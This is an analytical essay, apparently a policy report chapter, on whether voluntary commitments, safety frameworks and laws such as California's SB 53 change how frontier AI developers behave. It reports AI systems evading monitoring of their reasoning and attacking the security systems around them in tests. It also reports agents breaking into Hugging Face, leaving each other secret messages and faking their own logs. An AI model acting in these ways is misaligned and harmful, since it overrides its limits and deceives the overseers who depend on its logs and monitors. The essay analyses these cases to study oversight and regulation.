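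OpenAI's own tests had made Astra look much better. In one set, the company gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. These results and the less favourable ones could both be right, since the scenarios differed, but the contrast shows how much a developer's conclusion can depend on which test it chooses.

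OpenAI released the model anyway, even though it had found that Astra-class models could evade its monitoring of their reasoning when testers told them to try. The release counts against the idea that UK AISI's tests restrained OpenAI, although the company may have relied on the filters that the institute had switched off. The tests could also have led to stronger filters without delaying the release. Outsiders would need to know when OpenAI received the results and what it changed afterwards to tell whether the tests had an effect.

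### The model that OpenAI held back

UK AISI published its findings on 28 September. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The timing alone doesn't show that the findings caused this decision, because they were about the earlier model and OpenAI had presumably tested the newer one before that day. The institute's work could still have influenced the decision if it had led OpenAI to raise its standard after the September release.

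A sceptic would say that OpenAI gave up little. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, so customers already had a powerful new model. If GPT-6.1 had broken into a customer's network, OpenAI would have lost far more than it gained from an early release. GPT-6.1 may also have been disappointing in other ways, and OpenAI may have cited safety because it was the more flattering explanation.

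Even so, this case is harder for sceptics to explain than the August halt. OpenAI gave up a finished release rather than a few weeks, while its competitors were launching new models. It did so soon after judging a Critical model safe enough to sell, which suggests that its standard was more than a formality. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI published which test the model had failed and whether it had set the pass mark beforehand. For the August halt, internal messages from late July and the release schedule from before the break-in would show whether managers were thinking mainly about the framework, the accident or the likely reaction in Washington.

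### Customers, insurers and courts

A business that gives an AI agent access to its network has good reason to care whether the agent stays within its instructions. OpenAI seems to have had such customers in mind. It stressed that the July incident had not affected customer data or how its products worked, and it gave Astra monitoring that stops suspicious activity. Without seeing the customers' contracts, outsiders can't tell how much of this large customers asked for.

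The same customers want their work done without interruption. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action. But for businesses that have built the model into their own software, the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI promised to keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce such interruptions. Security firms also want to use the model's hacking ability to find flaws before attackers do, and OpenAI planned to widen their access after the launch. Customers may therefore push for strong safeguards before a release and weaker ones after it.

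Insurers could act almost like regulators by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them until they pass an inspection. So far they have seemed more interested in avoiding the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A company without cover bears its own losses, which should make it choose its AI products more carefully. But if insurers leave the market, nobody sets premiums that reward safer products. When developers do have cover, it can make them less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage.

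Legal liability can also both help and hinder safety. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the July break-in was likely to raise questions about liability. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, though Delangue later said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm. A less forgiving victim might have sued. The prospect of damages gives a developer a reason to isolate its tests properly. Lawsuits similarly helped make GPT-4o a burden to OpenAI. But a lawyer could use a record like the May warning to argue that the company knew of the danger, so fear of lawsuits can discourage staff from writing down problems that the company needs to fix.

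### Rivals, investors and the stock market

A developer that has paused at its own expense would like its competitors to pause too. On 18 August OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries, and in November OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on capability. Self-interest would lead a company to make these proposals, but so would sincere concern, because a pause by one company does little good if the others carry on.

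Investors sometimes ask for caution. In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely shelved a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT after employees, advisers and investors objected, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode "indefinitely"* (2026). They worried, among other things, that users would become emotionally attached to the chatbot. But OpenAI was also concentrating on its main products as competition from Anthropic and Google grew, so shelving a side project made commercial sense even without the objections.

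Investors can also find warnings bad for business. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, although another called the company's warnings credible. They might all care about the value of their shares and disagree only about whether frankness about the dangers raises it.

Selling shares to the public adds legal duties. A listed American company has to tell investors about serious risks to its business, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. A developer that boasts of its safeguards while its staff know they are failing therefore risks lawsuits as well as bad press. But a listed company also reports its results every quarter, and many employees hold shares, so a long pause in development would quickly affect the value of those shares.

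In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares. OpenAI announced a halt, while Anthropic said its safeguards made one unnecessary. Either statement could reassure investors, so the companies' plans to list don't explain why they chose differently. Anthropic listed its shares in November. By early December it had yet to decide, as a public company, whether to hold back a major model that its shareholders were counting on.

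## Do voluntary commitments last?

When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, it did roughly what it had promised in a document that no law enforced. In 2023 and 2024, most of what governments got from AI companies was promises like this, and people disagree about what they are worth.

Defenders of voluntary commitments say a public promise changes a company even if nobody can enforce it. They argue that the company hires people to carry it out, competitors copy it, and legislators later turn parts of it into law. Critics say a company keeps its promises while doing so is easy and rewrites them when they start to interfere with its plans. Both sides can explain why companies keep easy promises. They disagree about whether a company will keep a promise when that means losing money or its lead over competitors, and there have been few chances to find out.

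### The White House promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, among them IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
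- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward people who report flaws;
- label AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do;
- research the risks to society;
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The voluntary commitments were meant to last until laws on the same subjects took effect. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

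Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363. The whole team settled the rest.

Wang and colleagues reported that the 16 companies scored 52 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best in that area, each meeting two of the three indicators.

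Some of the zeros are less alarming than they look, because several signatories hardly develop models and describing defences in detail may help a thief. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so some disclosure was possible. High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling, partly because those that made no audio or image models passed automatically.

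One of the vaguer promises was to "empower" trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team in its published documents and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it, with documents that described safety assessments before a model's launch and teams with wide powers to block malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, did not earn it, regardless of what their teams could do in practice. Inflection's point is also hard to interpret, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

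The scores therefore measure what companies disclosed. Only the promise about public reporting required them to publish anything, and they could have fulfilled the other seven without disclosing it. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation.

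The study also cannot show what the promises caused, because nobody had scored the companies before July 2023. OpenAI hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023, so the White House promises probably had little to do with its point for outside red-teaming. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such promises in future report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done about each one and whether they would have done it anyway.

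The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed in September 2023 (their individual scores in the study average 42.9). The first group had slightly longer to publish, but Wang and colleagues think a more likely reason for the gap is that its members' business practices already suited the promises. The kind of company does seem to have mattered more than when it signed. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37 per cent, below the later group's average. The other six early signatories took the top six places, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers.

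### The Seoul deadline

In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to produce safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also promised that, in an extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. The South Korean company Naver and the start-up Magic published theirs that summer. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Abu Dhabi's G42 published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline. Nvidia had one by March. xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI missed the deadline.

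The best evidence that a voluntary commitment made companies act is that five companies produced frameworks within days of each other in February. All five had gone without one for more than a year after Anthropic published the first.

Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign is less helpful. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, and neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had signed, and they hadn't published one either. Signing seems to have influenced companies that wanted to look responsible in Washington and London, and to have had little effect on those that didn't care.

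### What the frameworks promise

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a vague document, and many did. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent.

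Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young industry, so they also calculated how a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Other developers had already put in writing much of what most frameworks lacked.

Loose wording also makes it hard to tell whether a promise has lasted. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps such as pausing development, and outsiders can hardly show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. All of the companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own staff than as a way for outsiders to hold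 it to account. Like Zhu, they examined only the documents, not what the companies did.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google drew the best-known accusation that a company had broken its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a report called a system card on 25 March 2025. Within days anyone could use the model for free. Google published a short system card on 16 April, which critics said gave almost no detail about tests for dangerous capabilities, and a fuller one on 28 April.

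That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its word. They wanted Google to define when a model counts as deployed, publish safety reports by then, and disclose which outsiders had tested the model and when. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers. It had earlier called the March release experimental.

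The dispute was about the meaning of "release", and the parliamentarians had the better argument. If a model counts as released only when the company stops calling it experimental, Google published in time, because it did not declare the model generally available until June. But people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and that definition lets a company decide when its promise takes effect by choosing the label.

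Google faced no penalty and never conceded that it had broken the Seoul commitments. In November 2025 it published a system card for its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the day of release. The parliamentarians' letter may have contributed to that, though researchers had been making the same complaint since March and new disclosure laws were about to take effect. The commitments did at least let the parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking a promise, rather than only criticize it for publishing the earlier report late.

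### A promise that Anthropic kept

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, Anthropic made a more demanding promise than publishing a report on time. If a model might significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, Anthropic would have to apply stricter protections, called ASL-3. These included filters to block dangerous answers and better security against criminals and other non-state attackers who might steal the model's weights.

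In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached that level, so the company applied the protections. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop more accurate filters and the protections proved feasible at reasonable cost. This is the defenders' best example from before 2026, because the company had made the promise in advance, the protections took substantial work, and they were still in place a year later.

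But Anthropic had also made the promise easier to keep. That same month, it narrowed the list of attackers the new security had to stop, excluding all employees with access to the systems that process model weights. It said the dangers at this level did not require protection against these employees. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that earlier, in 2024, it finished a round of tests three days late and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but both changes made its rules less demanding.

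There is stronger evidence that the promises spread between companies. OpenAI (2023) credited other organizations' responsible scaling policies in its first framework, which it described as another way to meet its promises to the White House. In the 2025 version, OpenAI noted that two new kinds of report resembled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Companies seldom credit competitors in their own policies unless those competitors influenced them. California, New York and the European Union have since required frameworks by law. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic each wrote a separate document to satisfy such laws, which leaves them freer to change their voluntary frameworks.

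### How the promises to pause changed

Pause commitments are the best test of whether promises last, because a developer that keeps one could lose ground to its competitors. In a 2023 passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Three of the largest developers have since changed what they promise. The table compares the 2025 and 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and two versions each of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

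| Developer | Earlier promise | Later promise | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025: if a model in training matched one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | February 2026: of the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful set the pace |
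| OpenAI | December 2023: it would develop a model further only if the risk that remained after safeguards was "high" or below | April 2025: at the "critical" level, "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, but "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | More capable models, more frequent releases, more competitors and more experience |
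| Google DeepMind | May 2024: if safeguards were not ready in time, it would put deployment or development on hold or take other precautions | February 2025: its response might include a hold, and its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules | Safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers have them |

Anthropic's earlier promise was already less firm than it sounded. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened that exception to say it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic admitted the risk and pressed the US government to act. The wider exception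 was in a footnote, and many readers took the pause commitment to be binding. Companies had already copied each other's promises, and within the next six months Google DeepMind and OpenAI added similar conditions about competitors.

The 2026 policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up research in fields such as AI or weapons. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, it will match them, and delay if necessary. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has such a model and is not containing the risk. Anthropic may then go ahead, but if its argument for doing so rests largely on the danger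 of competitors' models, it must explain this in a published report, and its board and an outside trust must approve.

OpenAI kept more of its promise. Its exception for when competitors are careless drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported, but it applies only if overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also changed the levels that trigger a halt, making the critical level easier to reach for hacking but harder for self-improvement. In 2023, a model reached the critical level for hacking if it could find and exploit serious flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only for many well-protected critical systems, and OpenAI restricted Astra under this newer definition. For self-improvement, a model qualified in 2023 if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the computing that training needs. Since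 2025, it has had to outperform human research scientists, or make progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main risks.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their promises to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers said this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

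The finding is right about the documents, but it groups together very different changes. OpenAI still had a written duty to halt, and it did so two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Anthropic no longer had such a duty. In April it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and by September it too had paused some training. So companies stopped work over safety in the same year that reviewers found their promises to do so at their weakest. The wording of a pause commitment seems to be a poor guide to what a company will do after a serious accident. It may be a better guide when there has been no accident, but there is hardly any evidence about that.

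### Could one company have kept its promise alone?

Anthropic's defence is that its old policy required things no single company could deliver. It gave three reasons in February 2026. First, its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick checks of biological knowledge, so the results no longer showed that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. Second, the US government had turned against regulation, so a company that announced a danger could not expect the government to make others act on it. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for future models. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

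A pause commitment exists for the case in which a developer can't get its safeguards ready in time, so the impossibility of the safeguards does not explain why Anthropic dropped its commitment. Any developer can stop training, but competition makes a promise to do so hard to keep. Anthropic's case therefore depends on its claim that stopping alone would make the world less safe.

The invented race between Halden and Corvid shows what is right about that claim. Each company earned $100 million if both tested and $90 million if both rushed. If Halden promises to test whatever Corvid does, Corvid rushes, because that earns it $120 million. Halden then earns $60 million, which is $30 million less than if both had rushed, and Corvid's untested model is on the market anyway.

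Now suppose Halden promises to test only as long as Corvid does, and can still speed up if it catches Corvid rushing. If p is the chance that Halden finds out in time, Corvid can expect to earn

90p + 120(1 − p) = 120 − 30p

by rushing, in millions of dollars. That is less than the $100 million it would earn by testing only if p is greater than two-thirds. A conditional promise can therefore achieve more than an unconditional one, but only if the companies can see fairly well what their competitors are doing.

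At present, companies mostly can't tell how careful their competitors are, so the starting point of a conditional promise matters. Under Anthropic's old policy, the strong safeguards applied unless a competitor proved careless. Williams and Freund point out that under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level and adopts stronger safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Without good evidence about its competitors, Anthropic had to keep the strong safeguards under the old policy but can go ahead without them under the new one.

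The race argument also leaves out how a pause would affect governments. If a leading developer had stopped work and said why, its warning would have been believable because stopping is costly, and it might have led to the common rules that Anthropic says are needed. Williams and Freund expect much less reaction to a published report that says the risk is too high but the company will release the model anyway. They also think a company that blames a lack of common rules should lobby harder for them. Four months later Anthropic called for mandatory testing, although in the bill that leaked in October it chose the weakest of its own options for blocking models.

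Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. When an expensive rule depends on a company's own measurements, the company also has a reason to measure low, or to play down how much risk it adds. They would rather Anthropic admit what it won't do and publish more about the risks. Mowshowitz, however, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now thought developers' safety promises were worthless.

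Both reactions are reasonable. Anthropic probably would not have kept the old promise under real pressure from competitors, and dropping it openly was more honest than invoking a footnote later. But people trusted the company, and some went to work there, partly because they believed the promise was firm. Anthropic benefited from that belief for more than two years and did little to correct it.

### What would settle the question

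The timing of the changes would be good evidence of whether critics or defenders are right. We would expect companies to weaken a promise shortly before it starts to bind if critics are right, and to change it after evidence that it works badly, however far away the danger is, if defenders are right. Researchers could check this with Zhu's collection of commitments if someone added how close the company's models were to the relevant danger level at the time of each change.

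Anthropic's case fits the critics' prediction, though not perfectly. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its latest model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Reaching that level would not have forced a pause, because the company already had the required security and only had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks. The next level would have required security against theft by governments, which Anthropic did not expect to achieve alone.

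To judge whether the White House promises changed what companies did, researchers still need internal company figures on budgets and staffing for red-teaming and security from 2022 to 2024. These would show whether spending rose after July 2023, and whether it rose more at companies that signed than at similar ones that didn't.

OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and the new version will be another test of whether voluntary commitments last. The company now knows the drawbacks of restricting a model at the critical level. Critics would expect it to raise that level or give managers more discretion, while defenders would expect it to keep the duty to halt.

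Anthropic's remaining promise is to delay if it believes it has a significant lead. So far, only Anthropic can say when that promise applies. It could make the promise easier to check by stating, with each major release, whether it believes it has such a lead.

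## Do binding laws change conduct or only documents?

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks some embarrassment. Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework has also risked a fine in California, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws with similar duties. The think tank Brookings described California's law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable accountability. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), however, concluded that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions".

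Both sides agree that these laws produce documents, but they disagree about whether requiring a company to publish its safety rules changes how it tests, secures or releases its models.

### Compliance on paper

The sceptics can point to American employment laws that banned discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. In work published from 1992 onwards, the sociologist Lauren Edelman found that employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Employers could use these to show respect for the law whether or not they changed how they hired or promoted people. Judges then began to accept the policies as evidence of fair treatment, so employers had helped to decide what counted as compliance.

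Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for the results increased it more. A law that makes someone responsible for an outcome may therefore achieve more than one that only requires a policy.

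Engineering firms can also satisfy a regulator without removing the danger. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes organizations whose risk management is disconnected from reducing risk. In one example, Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and after a series of fatal accidents the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

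Symbolic compliance, in which a company changes its documents but not its conduct, should be easier in AI than in aviation. Boeing's regulator had decades of experience and could refuse to certify an aircraft. The officials who enforce AI laws have less experience, and there is no agreed way to measure the worst risks.

### What the laws require

The three American state laws are very similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's rules also require developers to reduce risks.

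| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
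| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that supply such models in the EU, with stricter duties for the most advanced | Document every model; for the most advanced, notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

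California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which is $1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion. Even if the European Commission caught only one breach in four, a fine that size would deter a breach worth up to $300 million to the developer. A single $1 million fine would deter a developer that large from almost nothing, although a long breach could count as many violations.

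SB 53 also leaves the content of the rules to the company. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the law holds a company to whatever it has promised, making more promises creates more legal risk, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove them.

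Supporters accept this as a consequence of acting early. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that rules written too soon could lock in methods that don't work, while waiting for proof could leave people exposed. They would let companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and give officials the means to check it. They concede that California still needs stronger evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. At present, the state mostly trusts companies and does little to verify what they disclose.

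In the EU, a Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does.

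A 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems that are part of a regulated product. It left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

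### xAI before and after

Any effect these laws have on companies should be easiest to see at one that had disclosed little. xAI released its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025 without a system card, and researchers at rival companies criticized the omission. The EU duties took effect on 2 August. On 20 August xAI published a card for Grok 4, along with its overdue safety framework. Its next releases, Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November, each had a card from the start.

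The timing is consistent with the law having prompted the change, and xAI had signed the code's safety chapter just before the duties began. July's criticism could also explain the August card, but it explains the later cards less well, because few people were still complaining when they came out. xAI didn't say why it had changed.

The cards' contents are less encouraging. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.1 was about three times as sycophantic as Grok 4 and somewhat less honest. xAI published those results and released the model anyway. It also did badly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index that December, months after the EU duties began. Later that month it sued over a separate California law on disclosing training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

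xAI did change a product in January 2026, when Grok was producing sexualized images of real people on the social network X. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, and British and Californian authorities opened investigations. X then restricted the feature. The EU opened its own investigation later that month under the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms, so it can't have caused the first restrictions. Here officials were enforcing laws against a specific harm that anyone could see, and they could shut the product out of a market.

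Few other companies seem to have written their first safety framework because of SB 53. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one during 2025, before the law took effect. SB 53 has mostly led companies that already had a framework to write a second document.

### Accusations that OpenAI broke its own rules

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "high" for hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

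OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted it had no definitive way to measure that kind of autonomy. OpenAI had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said he did not find the original wording ambiguous.

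The employers Edelman studied could influence what a vague law meant. OpenAI wrote its vague rule itself, then explained it when a product was ready. The explanation may have been honest, but a rule does little to restrain a release if the company that wrote it can clarify its meaning on release day.

The second accusation is harder to answer. In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy such laws. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its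 older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no category for loss of control.

Even this alleged breach is mainly about documents, since OpenAI may have studied loss of control without publishing a tier. The company had been free to choose its own rules, and printing four numbers in each system card would have taken little work. Their absence suggests that the staff who prepared the releases were not working from the framework the lawyers had published. Kroll and colleagues warn about the same kind of gap between written rules and practice.

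SB 53 probably doesn't explain the August halt, because OpenAI's restrictions on Astra followed the Preparedness Framework, which the company treats as the basis of its safety work. The newer document describes for regulators how that work meets their requirements.

In February the California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not yet announced a fine under SB 53.

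### The break-in that California's law did not cover

California's SB 53 was meant to ensure that officials learned about dangerous incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 10 August, an official from the state's emergency office told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

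The reporting threshold is high because three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

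Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigation, published after the August hearing, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. These findings make deception much easier to establish. Whether the attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe is still open to argument, and a company has to decide this before it knows whether to report. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need the report to find out how serious an incident was. Even a legally required report has to include little more than the date of the incident and a short description.

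OpenAI disclosed the same break-in to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the AI Act required it to. The Code of Practice calls for serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, even if no one is hurt. The wording of a law therefore affected what officials learned, though OpenAI had also told the public, and Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may escape the EU's rules too.

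SB 53's whistleblower protections are also narrow. The law bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to silence covered employees, which protects some employees from agreements like those OpenAI dropped in 2024. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for concerns. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protections now cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers that a monitoring system has been disconnected may not be covered.

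From 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports, with names removed. These summaries will give the first official count of how often companies have used these channels. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious had happened, or that serious events had happened but fell outside the definition of a reportable incident.

### Older laws and new investigators

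California pursued OpenAI anyway, largely with powers it had before SB 53. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general wrote that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cited press reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data their tests produced.

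California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety claims deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Prosecutors used both kinds of claim long before there were laws about frontier models.

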